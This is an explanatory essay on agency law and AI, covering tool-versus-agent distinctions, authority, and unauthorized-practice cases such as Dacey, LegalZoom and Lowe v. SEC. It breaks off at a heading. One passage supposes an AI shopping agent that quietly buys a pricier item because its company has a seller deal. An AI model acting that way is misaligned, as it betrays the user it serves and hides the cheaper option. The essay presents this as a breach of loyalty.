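# When tailored AI output makes a tool into an agent acting for someone

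## What separates a tool from an agent

A tool is something a person uses, such as a dictionary, calculator or tax program. An agent, such as a lawyer or stockbroker, acts for a person. The difference affects who is responsible for the result. Someone who uses a tool badly is responsible for what happens, but if the tool was defective, she may have a claim against its maker. An agent can commit the person she acts for to a contract, owes that person loyalty and, in some occupations, needs a license.

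Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have made tools and agents harder to tell apart. A chatbot can explain eviction law to anyone who asks, much as a book does. The same chatbot can read one tenant's lease and recommend what she should do, and if its maker has connected it to a browser and an e-mail account, it can carry out the recommendation. The questions are whether the degree of personalization and the amount of choice involved in producing the output make the chatbot an agent acting for her, and who is then responsible for what happens.

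### Three meanings of "agent"

Engineers use the word "agent" broadly. Desai and Riedl (2026) report in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their AI textbook, expect a computer agent to operate autonomously, perceive its environment, persist over time, adapt to change and pursue goals. Samir Chopra and Laurence White counted even smart thermostats as agents in a 2011 book on the legal status of artificial agents. The word now mostly refers to systems that do more than a chatbot. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) contrasts "copilots", which produce content on request, with "autopilots", which plan and take actions toward a user's goal with little human involvement. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that the technical definition does not require the system to be a person or to have legal authority to act.

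In law, an agent is the party in a relationship who acts for the other. A skilled negotiator who works for nobody is therefore not an agent. A minor can be an agent, and can even bind an adult to a contract that the minor could not make for himself.

In *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, DeMott writes that agency in philosophy is a property of a subject with purposes and desires. Anyone who has it in the full sense is open to praise and blame. In a looser moral sense, an agent is a delegate, someone or something to whom a person hands her own decisions, whether or not any legal tie exists. Economists use a similar idea. Michael Jensen and William Meckling's classic definition of an agency relationship includes handing over some decision-making authority. Powell observes in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* that the legal definition does not include this. So exercising judgment makes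 an AI system look like a delegate, but it is not what makes someone an agent in law.

### The legal definition

American courts commonly start from section 1.01 of the *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a systematic statement of judge-made law by the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, judges and scholars. That section defines agency as the fiduciary relationship that arises when one person, the principal, shows another person, the agent, that she wants the agent to act on her behalf and under her control, and the agent agrees. Deborah DeMott, the Duke University law professor who was the Restatement's lead drafter, writes in *Defining agency and its scope* (2015) that there is no agency if any element is missing.

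Both sides must assent, though usually they need no written contract. The parties' label for their relationship does not decide whether it is an agency. If an agreement sets up the structure of an agency, a clause disclaiming fiduciary duties does not remove them, although courts applying Minnesota law give such disclaimers more weight.

Acting on someone's behalf means representing that person. DeMott describes the agent as an extension of the principal, not a substitute. An agent interprets instructions as the principal would now wish, whereas a trustee decides what is best for a beneficiary. Expecting to gain from someone's work does not make that person one's agent. In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), a sponsor gave $8,000 to the operator of a website that published a defamatory e-mail. The sponsor was not liable as a principal because the sponsorship agreement gave it no right to control what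 the operator published.

Control includes the power to give new instructions while the work is under way. In *Johnson v. Priceline.com* (2013), a federal appeals court rejected a claim much like the AI cases because the customers lacked that power. Customers of the travel site could bid for a hotel room by naming a price, dates, an area and a minimum star rating. Priceline chose a hotel from its own inventory, booked it, and kept the difference when the room cost less than the bid. Customers sued, arguing that Priceline was their agent and had taken a secret profit. The court found that once a customer had submitted a bid, she had no further say over how Priceline obtained the room or at what price, and the transaction was so nearly instantaneous that she had no time to exercise control. Priceline was therefore not her agent, even though it fitted the booking to her, chose the hotel and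 dealt with it. A user who could correct an AI system during an hour of work would have more control than Priceline's customers had.

Loyalty, the fiduciary element, requires the agent to act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. The agent may not take a benefit from a third party, or deal with the principal on behalf of an adversary, unless the principal gives informed consent. In *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013), the sponsors of a California ballot measure wanted to defend it in court as agents of the state. The US Supreme Court found both control and loyalty missing, because the sponsors answered to nobody and owed the state's people no fiduciary duty.

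### Authority

An agent's power to bind the principal depends on authority, which comes in two main forms. Under section 2.01, an agent has actual authority when she reasonably believes, from the principal's words or conduct toward her, that the principal wishes her to act as she does. Because no one can spell out every detail, actual authority also covers what the agent reasonably understands the task to include, which lawyers call implied authority.

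Desai and Riedl give the example of an assistant who receives a document at 3 p.m. Her employer tells her that it is urgent and must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning, then picks up the phone. She pays $150 for FedEx, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. She probably had authority to spend that much, because the document was urgent and her employer said nothing about price. In another version, in Riedl and Desai's *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), the employer sets a limit of $100, and an assistant who spends $150 may have to pay the extra $50 herself.

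Apparent authority, which Commonwealth courts call ostensible authority, exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone has authority to act for a principal and can trace that belief to the principal's own words or conduct. DeMott, in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, discusses a man who bought scrap railcars from the railroad CSX with a check for $115,757.36 that bounced. CSX sued Recovery Express, a company that had given him an e-mail address at its domain. Recovery Express won because the address showed some association with the company, but not the power to buy railcars for it. In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917), by contrast, a record company had to honor contracts that its agent made with singers on the trade's usual terms, even though the agent had violated private instructions that the singers could not have known about.

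### Why a program counts as an instrument

All these rules require the agent to be a person. Section 1.04 of the Restatement defines a person as an individual, a government, or an organization or other entity that can hold rights and owe duties. According to comment e to that section, which Powell quotes, a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent, and programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them." Animals cannot be principals or agents either, and the drafters' notes cite a case in which a dog counted as a dangerous weapon under an armed-robbery statute.

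The notes also draw on an article by Joseph Sommer, who argued that a programmed machine is not an agent because it owes no duties, has no will apart from its programming, cannot be a party to a lawsuit and has no interests of its own. Kleinberger's textbook (2011) extends the exclusion to programs that serve as intermediaries. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute for the American states, calls a program that acts without an individual's review an "electronic agent", but its official commentary describes such a program as a tool.

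This classification is strict on the user. DeMott compares a program to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine, and concludes that a malfunction has the same agency-law consequences for the user even if neither the user nor the designer anticipated it. An employer can escape liability for an employee who goes off on a "frolic", but the user of a program has no such defense because a machine cannot leave its employment.

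Comment e describes programs "at present," and critics rely on that qualifier. Powell argues that the drafters had in mind automated systems with fixed responses, and that the law should recognize autonomous ones as persons. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, proposed treating sufficiently sophisticated programs as legal agents to protect both users and the people who deal with them. Desai and Riedl fear that personhood for software would instead bring liability shields and erode accountability. Sommer's point about programming is weaker now than in 2006, because no programmer writes a language model's answers in advance. His other reasons still hold, since no legal system has yet given an AI system personhood, as Blycha and colleagues note, and a program has no assets to pay a judgment.

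Calling a program an instrument does not settle whose instrument it is. A typewriter has one user at a time, but when a tenant uses a chatbot to get answers, the company that runs it is also using it to provide them. The company is a legal person and could in principle be the tenant's agent, acting through the program. The customers in *Johnson* sued Priceline on a similar theory. They lost because they lacked control over Priceline, not because software had done the booking.

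### Four features that vary independently

Distinguishing four features of an AI system's work makes the cases easier to compare. Tailoring means fitting an output to the facts of one identified person's situation. Judgment means making a choice that the user did not make herself, by criteria she did not fully specify. A form letter with the recipient's name and balance filled in is tailored but involves no judgment. A restaurant guide's list of the ten best places in town requires judgment, although it isn't tailored to any one reader.

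Outward action means doing something that affects third parties, such as filing, buying or rejecting, rather than telling the user something. A standing order at a bank acts outwardly every month but involves no judgment. Riedl and Desai explain that outward action matters because a system that only produces text can do harm only if a human interprets the text and acts on it. Outward action is also close to the core of legal agency, since an agent must be able to affect the principal's legal relations with others. Advice alone fits that definition poorly, although the rules of particular professions may cover it.

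Allegiance concerns whose interests the system is set up to serve. These may be the interests of the user, the provider (the company that makes the system available) or a deployer (a business that uses it with its own customers or applicants). Riedl and Desai imagine a shopper who wants an item for less than $500. Her AI agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys at $450 because the agent's company has a deal with the seller. The purchase is within her limit, and she may never learn of the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

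### One eviction notice, five kinds of help

Suppose a tenant receives an eviction notice and has a few days to file an answer in court. She might begin with a general guide that explains the procedure and lists common defenses, such as a faulty notice or a landlord's failure to make repairs. The guide is the same for every tenant, and she decides what applies to her.

A program that prints a defendant's typed answers in the right boxes of the court's form produces tailored output. The tailoring is shallow because she supplied the facts and chose her defense from a list.

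A more elaborate program asks the tenant when the notice arrived and whether the heating works, then selects the defense and completes the form. Selecting the defense involves judgment. The tenant supplied the facts, but the program's developers wrote the rule that led from those facts to a defense, and they wrote it before they knew anything about her.

Next she uploads her lease and the landlord's letters to a chatbot, which proposes a strategy and drafts an answer. This output is more tailored, since the draft may depend on a clause she had never noticed. It also involves more judgment, because it reflects choices about which facts matter, whether to settle and what to leave out, and no one wrote a rule for her combination of facts. But nothing has reached the court or the landlord, and she can discard the draft.

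Finally, an AI agent files the answer and negotiates with the landlord by e-mail. It may use no more tailoring or judgment than the chatbot did in its draft, but it also acts on the outside world, so a court now has a document in her name and the landlord has an offer. She told the agent to keep her in the apartment, and it is unclear whether that covers a promise to pay $200 more a month. The assistant faced the same question with the $150 courier, but here her home is at stake.

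A tool's place in this sequence does not determine whose interests it serves. A landlords' association could publish the guide, the chatbot's provider could earn fees by referring tenants to particular law firms, and a tenants' union could run the system that negotiates.

### Licensing, loyalty, contracts and damages

Licensing becomes an issue well before the last stage. Every American state forbids people without a law license from practicing law for others, and courts applying this rule to books, kits and form-filling software had to decide when publishing becomes practicing law. Those decisions depend mostly on tailoring and judgment, because a person can practice law without ever contacting the other side.

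The provider owes the tenant a duty of loyalty only if it has taken on a fiduciary role. It must then put her interests first and get her informed consent to any referral fee. If it has merely sold her a tool, she has her contract and whatever protection consumer law gives her.

Whether the landlord can hold the tenant to a settlement depends on how a court connects the AI agent's e-mails to the tenant. On DeMott's account, the tenant used an instrument, so its messages count as hers. But the AI developer Anthropic told investors in a November 2026 securities filing, which Blycha and colleagues quote, that it is unclear whether and when an AI agent's actions could bind its user or the business that deployed it.

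A program also differs from a human agent in who bears the loss from a mistake, such as a missed deadline that loses the tenant the apartment. An employer must pay for harm that an employee wrongfully causes within the scope of the job, and a human agent who breaches their own duties can owe the principal compensation. A program can't owe anything, so the tenant bears the loss unless she can show that the product was defective or that the provider broke a duty of its own. Scholars have proposed several ways of changing who bears it.

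## Legal self-help books, kits and software

Norman Dacey, a mutual fund salesman in Connecticut, was not a lawyer, and in the 1960s lawyers' organizations in two states took him to court for practicing law without a license. He lost in Connecticut, where he had prepared wills and trusts for individual customers, but won in New York, where he had published similar documents as a book of blank forms. The two cases nearly isolate the effect of tailoring. Courts elsewhere drew on the New York decision when they ruled on divorce kits and typing services.

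Lawyers distinguish legal information, which explains the law or a procedure to any reader, from legal advice, which applies the law to one person's circumstances to tell her what to do or sign. Anyone may give out legal information, but with few exceptions only a licensed lawyer may give other people legal advice.

### Wills and trusts for individual customers

According to the Supreme Court of Connecticut's *Grievance Committee v. Dacey* (1966), Dacey gave a 30-page booklet to customers with enough money to justify a trust, an arrangement in which a trustee holds property for someone's benefit. Six pages covered trusts in general, and the rest explained the "Dacey Trust" and supplied forms for it. The customer then told Dacey how he wanted his property divided, and Dacey filled in a will and a trust and supervised the signing. Dacey said he had prepared 65 or 70 wills or trusts over 13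 or 14 years.

Dacey argued that he only passed on printed forms and general information. The court found that he had altered the forms several times. One man's trust had special provisions for keeping a construction company running, and two other customers' trusts bore almost no resemblance to the booklet. The judges added that leaving a form alone would not have avoided the problem, because deciding that a form suits a customer unchanged takes as much legal judgment as deciding to change it. In their view, information became legal advice once Dacey directed it to a particular person's needs and to a document he had prepared for that person to sign.

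Dacey also had a conflict of interest. His will form put nearly the whole estate into the trust, which was to invest nearly all of it in one mutual fund, through Dacey, at a 6 percent commission. The court used the commission to show that he earned money from the documents even if he never billed for them. Its definition of legal advice did not depend on the commission, so a disinterested adviser who did the same work would also have needed a license.

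Dacey's lawyer tried to ask five customers whether they were satisfied. The trial judge disallowed the question, and the higher court agreed. Dacey was accused of practicing law without meeting the requirements for lawyers, and good work would not have been a defense.

### *How to Avoid Probate!*

In 1965 Dacey published his forms in a book called *How to Avoid Probate!* (probate is the court process for settling a dead person's estate). The book had about 55 pages of text and 310 pages of forms, with instructions on when to use each form and how to fill it in. It sold some 600,000 copies. A New York trial court held Dacey in contempt for practicing law and fined him $250.

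An appeals court upheld the ruling in *New York County Lawyers Assn v. Dacey* (1967). The majority reasoned that a clerk may copy out a form, but that choosing the proper form and explaining how to fill in the blanks is lawyers' work, which Dacey had done in print. They wrote that it would be "senseless" to let him sell to the public the particularized advice that he could not sell to one client.

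Stevens, dissenting in *New York County Lawyers' Ass'n v. Dacey*, wrote that the essential feature of legal practice is "the representation and the advising of a particular person in a particular situation." A law professor who lectures on wills is not practicing law, because nobody in the audience is about to apply the lecture to their own case. Publishers had long sold legal texts and legal forms, and Stevens saw no reason why combining them should require a license.

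Stevens also noted that Dacey had no relationship of confidence with his book's buyers, and that none of them relied on his discretion to choose a form suited to their needs. He observed that in every earlier case where a court had found unlawful practice, someone had employed the defendant, expressly or by implication. That condition resembles the mutual assent that agency law requires.

Six weeks later the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, reversed the decision in *New York Lawyers' Assn. v. Dacey* (1967) and adopted Stevens's dissent as its reasoning.

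Despite the dissent, the majority had a point. Dacey made a legal judgment when he told readers to use one form for a house and another for a bank account. But he made it for everyone at once, and each reader had to match her own facts to his instructions, so the book involved judgment without tailoring. The comparison with Connecticut is imperfect because Dacey had also met his customers there and earned commissions from them. As long as nobody could tailor a document without talking to the customer, courts had little need to say which of these differences mattered.

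### The secretary who asked questions

Marilyn Brumbaugh advertised "Marilyn's Secretarial Service" in Florida newspapers and charged $50 to type the papers for an uncontested divorce. According to *Florida Bar v. Brumbaugh* (Supreme Court of Florida, 1978), she helped several hundred customers in two years. She asked each customer whether the divorce involved custody, child support or alimony, picked the right one of her four sets of papers, typed in the details, and explained who should sign and where to file. No customer had complained or mistaken her for a lawyer.

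Florida's courts had until then been stricter than New York's, letting people sell legal forms only without instructions. The Florida Supreme Court dropped that restriction, partly because the US Supreme Court had recently confirmed that people have a right to represent themselves. Brumbaugh could sell forms and general printed explanations, and could type up a form if she only copied what the customer had given her in writing.

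Brumbaugh could not ask or answer questions about which forms a customer needed, how best to fill them in, where to file them or how to present evidence at the hearing. She also could not correct errors or omissions. The court reasoned that, although she had never claimed to be a lawyer, her customers had relied on her to some extent to prepare the papers properly.

Under this rule, a typist who notices that a customer has left out a child's name must leave it out too. The Florida Department of State's *As a notary, may I prepare legal documents for my customers?* gives notaries the same instruction about wills. They may sell the form and type what the customer wrote, but may not discuss how to complete it or correct mistakes. The rule is easy to police, which was part of its purpose. The Supreme Court of Florida explained in *Florida Bar v. Peake* that it wanted customers' directions in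 writing to make the limits easier to enforce.

Florida has since loosened the rule for standard forms approved by its Supreme Court. A notary using one of these forms may talk with the customer to get the facts that go in the blanks. For other forms, the rules published by The Florida Bar (2026) still allow a secretarial service to copy written information.

Brumbaugh used a short decision tree. She asked about custody, support and alimony, and the answers led to one of four packets. A program can follow the same steps without a face-to-face meeting, and by the 1990s consumers could buy such programs as packaged software.

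### Quicken Family Lawyer

*Policing the Self-Help Legal Market* (Fischer, 2000) describes how these programs worked. WillMaker asked the user questions, then selected and modified standard clauses to produce a will. TurboTax interviewed a taxpayer much as an accountant might and prepared the return from the answers. Fischer put consumer spending on self-help legal software at $10 million or more a year.

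One such program, Quicken Family Lawyer from Parsons Technology, had over 100 forms, including seven kinds of will. According to Quimbee's case summary, *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology, Inc*, the program asked questions to find the form best suited to the user and then produced a customized document. The packaging promised documents tailored to the buyer's situation. Casebriefs' *Unauthorized Practice Of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology, Inc* adds that when the buyer first started the program, it displayed a notice that it could not provide specific information for her exact situation. After that, she could find the notice only through the help menu.

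The committee that enforces the Texas ban on practicing law without a license sued Parsons. Texas law defined the practice of law to include any service requiring legal skill or knowledge, "such as preparing a will." In January 1999, federal judge Barefoot Sanders ruled that selling the program met that definition and barred the company from selling it in the state.

The ban lasted only months. While Parsons was appealing, the Texas legislature amended the statute so that the practice of law does not include making or selling software, as long as the product states "clearly and conspicuously" that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. In June the Fifth Circuit vacated the injunction and sent the case back, in *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology, Inc* (1999). In its short opinion, the court did not consider whether Sanders had read the old statute correctly.

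Under the amended law, a program may choose among forms and clauses and tailor a document to any degree, if the buyer has been warned. Texas thus addressed Stevens's concern about reliance but not his concern about particular persons. A warning might not change how much people rely on a program, particularly when the rest of the packaging encourages them to. Parsons's original notice might well have failed the new test, since most users would have seen it only once.

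### The Ziinet Bankruptcy Engine

In January 2002 Jayson Reynoso paid $219 for 60 days' access to a website called the Ziinet Bankruptcy Engine. Frankfort Digital Services ran the site, and its owner, Henry Ihejirika, was not a lawyer. The Ninth Circuit's *In re Reynoso* (2007) describes what happened next.

Reynoso typed his debts, income, assets and personal details into boxes. The program reworded his answers and worked out which official bankruptcy schedule each one belonged on. It then selected his exemptions, the legal provisions that let a bankrupt person keep certain property out of creditors' reach, and cited the California code section it had applied. Reynoso had not chosen the exemptions or entered the section number. He printed the finished forms and filed them.

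The program also wrote a statement for Reynoso to sign under penalty of perjury. It declared that he had prepared his own bankruptcy, that no other human had edited or reviewed the information, and that nobody had given him legal advice. The program entered "Not Applicable" in the spaces on the forms for the name of any paid preparer. The bankruptcy trustee noticed errors in the papers, questioned Reynoso and learned about the website.

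Federal law regulates non-lawyers who prepare bankruptcy papers for pay and limits them to typing. The judges held that Frankfort was such a preparer, even though nobody there had met its customers. They rejected its argument that it had only created software, which Reynoso then used to prepare his own forms. Customers supplied data and printed the result, as they would with any preparer, and Frankfort gave them a completed petition for a fee.

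The court then asked whether Frankfort had practiced law under California's rules, which allow non-lawyers to give clerical help with forms and to provide general instructions, such as those in a manual. It called Frankfort's service "personalized — albeit automated — counsel" and concluded that Frankfort had gone far beyond clerical work, mainly by choosing exemptions for the debtor. Choosing an exemption means deciding how the law classifies a piece of property and which available protection serves the debtor best. Earlier decisions had held that a person who makes this choice for a debtor, even without explaining it, exercises legal judgment.

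An earlier case against the same company shows how completely a user could depend on the program. Christiana Pillot paid $139 for it in 2001. Judge Donovan's ruling, *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2002), records that she did not know what an exemption was. The site's "Suggest Exemption" button matched a customer's property to the closest exemption. But the list of property that the program helped Pillot prepare omitted her clothes, jewelry, retirement account and checking account, among other things. Donovan valued the service at zero, ordered Frankfort to give up the fee and imposed $4,000 in fines. The case is a weaker precedent because Frankfort admitted that it had practiced law without a license.

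Advertising counted against Frankfort in both cases. On its site, Frankfort called the program an expert system that "knows the law," compared the service to a "top-notch bankruptcy lawyer," and sold access to a "Bankruptcy Vault" of supposed loopholes, including ways to hide a bankruptcy from credit bureaus. The Ninth Circuit relied on both these claims and the program's automated choices, and did not say whether either would have been enough alone. In a footnote, the judges expressed no view on whether "software alone, or other types of programs," would constitute the practice of law. The court therefore left open whether a program that chose exemptions but was not advertised this way would be practicing law.

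### LegalZoom's questionnaire

LegalZoom sold wills, incorporation papers and other documents through a website. Its Missouri customers brought a class action against it. Todd Janson had paid $121.95 for a will, and two others had paid $249 for the papers that set up their company. The customers claimed that LegalZoom had no right to prepare the documents, not that the documents were defective.

In *Janson et al v. LegalZoom.com, Inc* (2011), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri described how LegalZoom produced a document. A customer chose a type of document and answered questions on screen. The program skipped questions that earlier answers had made irrelevant, such as questions about children for a customer who had none. A LegalZoom employee then checked the answers for completeness, spelling and consistency, and contacted the customer if, for example, a name appeared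 in two versions. The program put the answers into a template that lawyers had written and removed the sections that did not apply. An employee fixed the page breaks, printed the document and mailed it to the customer, who saw it for the first time when it arrived. Any two Missouri customers who ordered the same document and gave the same answers received identical text.

LegalZoom asked Judge Nanette Laughrey to rule in its favor without a trial, relying on a 1978 case in which the Missouri Supreme Court had allowed the sale of do-it-yourself divorce kits as long as the sellers gave no personal advice. Laughrey accepted that LegalZoom could sell blank forms and general instructions online, but she thought its questionnaire service worked in the opposite way to a kit. LegalZoom's advertisement told customers that after they answered a few questions, "LegalZoom takes over," whereas the buyer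 of a kit had pages of instructions, selected the provisions that applied to her and understood that she was responsible for getting them right.

Laughrey wrote that "the role played by its human employees," not its delivery over the internet, took the service past self-help. She noted that employees checked the answers and the formatting, printed and shipped the documents, and were available to help by telephone and e-mail. More broadly, she reasoned that a LegalZoom employee had written the branching program using Missouri law, and that a computer in California could not prepare a legal document until a human had programmed it to do so. She saw little or no difference between this and a Missouri lawyer who asks a client a series of questions and drafts a document from the answers.

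Most of the case could therefore go to a jury. Laughrey dismissed only the claims about patent and trademark applications, where federal law overrides the state's licensing rules. She did not rule that LegalZoom broke the law, although her opinion strongly suggested that she leaned toward that view. The parties settled before trial.

### Do the two software rulings agree?

If *Janson* depended on the employees who handled each order, it conflicts with *Reynoso*. No one at Frankfort is known to have looked at Reynoso's answers, and Frankfort lost anyway. LegalZoom's employees did look, but they checked spelling and page breaks. The software did the legally important work of selecting clauses. A rule based on the proofreaders would let LegalZoom improve its legal position by dismissing them, and customers would then get documents with more mistakes. Laughrey had a precedent for giving weight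 to the proofreading, since the Florida court had forbidden Brumbaugh to correct errors. That rule made sense for a typist, whose corrections might conceal advice, but it fits poorly where a program has already done the drafting.

Laughrey's point about programming fits *Reynoso* better. Someone at Frankfort must have written the rules that matched property to exemptions, just as someone at LegalZoom wrote the rules for including clauses. On this view, the company practices law through its program. That agrees with the Restatement's treatment of programs as instruments of the persons who use them, and it explains why neither court had to ask whether a computer can practice law. But a person also wrote the instructions in *How to Avoid Probate!*, so human authorship alone cannot distinguish a service from a publication.

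Unlike Dacey's book, the companies took in one customer's facts and gave back a finished document. Both courts described customers who did little more than supply data. The decisions are alike in that respect, but the courts applied different laws. Missouri's statute covers anyone paid to help draw up a legal document, even if they give no advice. California's courts allow clerical form-filling and consider whether the service used legal judgment. LegalZoom's will questionnaire mostly dropped clauses that plainly did not apply, so it would have had a better chance in California than Ziinet did.

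### Is a decision tree only a long form?

LegalZoom's lawyers raised a serious objection to this in a 2011 brief. The plaintiffs had conceded that blank forms were lawful. A paper form can include an instruction to skip to question 12 if the reader has no children, and a booklet can include one to use a different form if she owns a house. A program that skips the questions for her applies the same rules to the same answers. The lawyers argued that the customer still created the document, and that software which follows a fixed path does not exercise discretion about anyone's particular needs.

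The identical output partly supports this argument, because it shows that nobody at LegalZoom considered Janson's circumstances and decided what would be best for him. But a careful lawyer would also give two clients with the same facts the same will, and she would still be advising both. Consistent output therefore shows only that someone settled the judgment in advance.

The number of possible results also weakens the comparison with a form. A customer buying a will answered about 50 questions. If only 20 of them were yes-or-no questions that each added or removed a clause, the template could produce more than a million different wills (2^20). That is too many for a publisher to print or a customer to search through.

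The plaintiffs replied that the customer did not select the template, choose between alternative wordings or see a draft. Someone using a paper form can see the clause she is crossing out and consider whether crossing it out is wise. A questionnaire never shows her the clause, so she still controls the facts but cannot check how they lead to the legal result.

How much this matters depends on the question. A customer knows whether she has children and can easily predict that a will for a childless person will leave nothing to children, so the paper form and the program are equivalent there. Pillot, however, could not review a choice of exemptions because she did not know what an exemption was. One of LegalZoom's questions about wills falls between these cases. LegalZoom asked whether the customer wanted to protect her personal representative, the person who settles her estate, from liability,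 and then told her that most people had answered yes. The choice was formally hers, and every customer saw the same statement, but one who did not understand the question would probably have taken it as a recommendation.

So the objection succeeds against a rule that treats every branching program as a lawyer, but it is much weaker when a program turns everyday facts into legal conclusions the user cannot judge. Few of the statutes and opinions make this distinction. Chatbots have made it more pressing, because they can draw such conclusions without a decision tree that a court could inspect.

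### Protecting the public and protecting lawyers

Lawyers gain when the law forbids others to do their work, and they have done much of the enforcing. Six of the nine members of the Texas committee that sued Parsons were lawyers. The Florida Bar brought the case against Brumbaugh though no customer had complained. The bar also did not claim that anyone had been harmed in *The Florida Bar v. Furman*, a Supreme Court of Florida case about another woman who prepared divorce papers, for no more than $50. In *A self-anointed priesthood* (1999), the columnist Scott Bradner compared the Texas ban on Quicken Family Lawyer to the days when priests did the reading for ordinary people.

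The federal antitrust agencies share part of this concern. In 2016 the Federal Trade Commission's staff and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division urged North Carolina's legislators to weigh the benefits of interactive legal-form software when defining the practice of law. They wrote that such programs may cost consumers less than a lawyer and push lawyers' prices down. The Florida justices had acknowledged the danger in *Brumbaugh*, writing that professions naturally act in their own interest, so courts must look closely at any rule that limits competition in legal services.

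Fortune's *Can software practice law* (2011) quoted Ken Friedman, a vice president of LegalZoom, as saying that there had been so few legal challenges in a decade largely because no one was being harmed.

However, a lack of complaints is weak evidence about legal documents. A badly drafted will causes no trouble until the person who made it dies, and a customer who does not know what an exemption is will not notice losing one. Justice Karl, who agreed with the result in *Brumbaugh*, wrote separately that critics of lawyers' selfishness tend to overlook a real need to protect the public from incompetent advisers. The Ziinet cases support his view. The website told Pillot to leave her Social Security number off her petition and advised customers on how to manipulate the bankruptcy process, conduct for which a licensed lawyer would risk losing the license.

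That argument justifies some regulation, but it does not show that a ban is the best kind. The harm in the Ziinet cases came from bad advice, concealment and missing assets, and a rule against deceptive or defective products could have covered all three. The plaintiffs who sued LegalZoom did not have to show that its product was defective. A licensing rule blocks good programs as well as bad ones, and people who lose access to a good one may have no lawyer to turn to instead.

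A licensing case also does little to compensate a person with a bad document. Fischer imagines a landlord who uses a program to write a lease that proves flawed, and asks where she could seek a remedy and whether she assumed the risk by buying the program. Missouri lets customers of an unlicensed practitioner sue for three times the fee, which would have been $365.85 for Janson's will. His heirs could lose far more if the will failed. In Texas, a proper warning label now protects the seller from accusations of practicing law, but the amendment that the Fifth Circuit quoted does not settle who bears the loss when the program makes a mistake.

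## Investment newsletters and personal advice: Lowe v. SEC

Anyone who sells advice about stocks and bonds in the United States generally has to register as an investment adviser with a state or with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 makes an exception for publishers, so the SEC and the courts have had to decide which sellers of advice are publishers and which are advisers. Their answer depends on personalization more explicitly than the rules on legal forms do. The distinction affects more than registration, because an adviser owes its clients a duty of loyalty that a publisher does not owe its readers.

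### A barred adviser goes on publishing

Christopher Lowe ran a registered advisory firm from 1974 to 1981. During those years courts convicted him of misappropriating a client's money, tampering with evidence to cover up a fraud and stealing from a bank, among other things. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's brief against him, when a client asked for the return of $10,000, Lowe wrote at least five checks, all of which bounced, and later showed a court a $10 money order doctored to read $10,000.

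The SEC revoked the firm's registration in 1981 and barred Lowe from working with any investment adviser, but he kept selling newsletters. The main one had between 3,000 and 19,000 subscribers (*Lowe v. SEC*, U.S. Supreme Court, 1985). It contained market commentary and recommendations to buy, sell or hold particular stocks. Lowe advertised a telephone hotline and two issues a month, but he published only eight issues in 15 months. The SEC did not contend that the newsletters were false, and there was no evidence that Lowe traded in the stocks he discussed.

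The trial court's ruling, *SEC v. Lowe* (1983), let Lowe publish but prohibited personal professional contact with his readers by telephone, by individual letter or in person. An appeals court then stopped the newsletters too, comparing him to a disbarred lawyer who sells legal advice. At the Supreme Court, Lowe did not contest the loss of a hotline for personal advice, so the dispute there was only about whether he could recommend stocks to thousands of subscribers at once.

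### Why the newsletters were not advice to clients

The Act defines an adviser as anyone who, for compensation, is in the business of advising others about securities, "either directly or through publications or writings." It excludes the publisher of a bona fide newspaper or financial publication "of general and regular circulation." All eight justices who took part agreed that Lowe could publish, and five of them relied on this exclusion.

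Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote for the five, reasoned much like the New York judge, also named Stevens, who had sided with Dacey over his book of forms. He noted that investment counselors had told Congress in 1940 that their business was "tailor-made" and that they considered it a failure not to see a client often. The Act also refers repeatedly to "clients" rather than "subscribers." Stevens concluded that Congress meant to regulate people who fit their advice to a client's concerns. Lowe's newsletters named specific stocks, but he did not tailor them to any subscriber's portfolio. They were "bona fide" because they contained disinterested commentary rather than promotion, and "regular" because Lowe did not time them to market events. Lowe's criminal record did not matter because "bona fide" describes the publication, not the publisher.

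The exclusion applies as long as communications with subscribers "remain entirely impersonal." In a footnote, Stevens noted that the SEC had not shown that Lowe had authority over subscribers' funds, that they had delegated decisions about their accounts to him, or that he had dealt with them individually about their investments. The list covers both tailoring and the power to act, and Stevens did not say whether either alone would have been enough.

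Justice Byron White, joined by two colleagues, thought this was a misreading of the Act. The Act's definition of an investment adviser expressly includes those who give advice through publications, and 165 of the roughly 750 firms that registered in its first year gave advice only that way. White also worried about scalping, in which an adviser buys a stock, recommends it, and sells when readers' orders push up the price. In *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963), a case against a newsletter publisher, the Supreme Court had held that courts could make an adviser disclose this practice to clients.

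White's argument was stronger. Stevens wrote that the dangers of fraud in personal advice "are not replicated" in publications sold on an open market, but scalping works best with a large readership, and a publisher can betray readers without knowing anything about them. Stevens replied that other laws against fraud remained available. Even if they did, personalization is a poor guide to where conflicts of interest arise, though it decides who owes a fiduciary duty.

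### White's test for professional practice

Because White thought the Act covered Lowe, he had to decide whether the First Amendment allowed the government to stop Lowe from publishing. He reasoned that a state may license lawyers, even though most of their work consists of words, but may not license editorial writers, even if it declares them fiduciaries for their readers.

In White's view, someone who "takes the affairs of a client personally in hand" and purports to exercise judgment for that client, in light of the client's own needs and circumstances, is practicing a profession, and the state may require a license. The person's speech is incidental to that practice, much as the words of an offer are incidental to making a contract. Without that personal connection, a licensing law restricts speech itself and has to survive First Amendment review, and White concluded that the ban on Lowe's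 newsletters did not.

This test requires tailoring and judgment on someone's behalf, but not outward action. Two of its phrases are hard to apply to software. Taking someone's affairs in hand suggests a continuing relationship, which a single chatbot answer may not create. The word "purports" makes the provider's own description of its service relevant, so a disclaimer could count in the provider's favor and a boastful advertisement could count against it.

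### From a questionnaire to a portfolio

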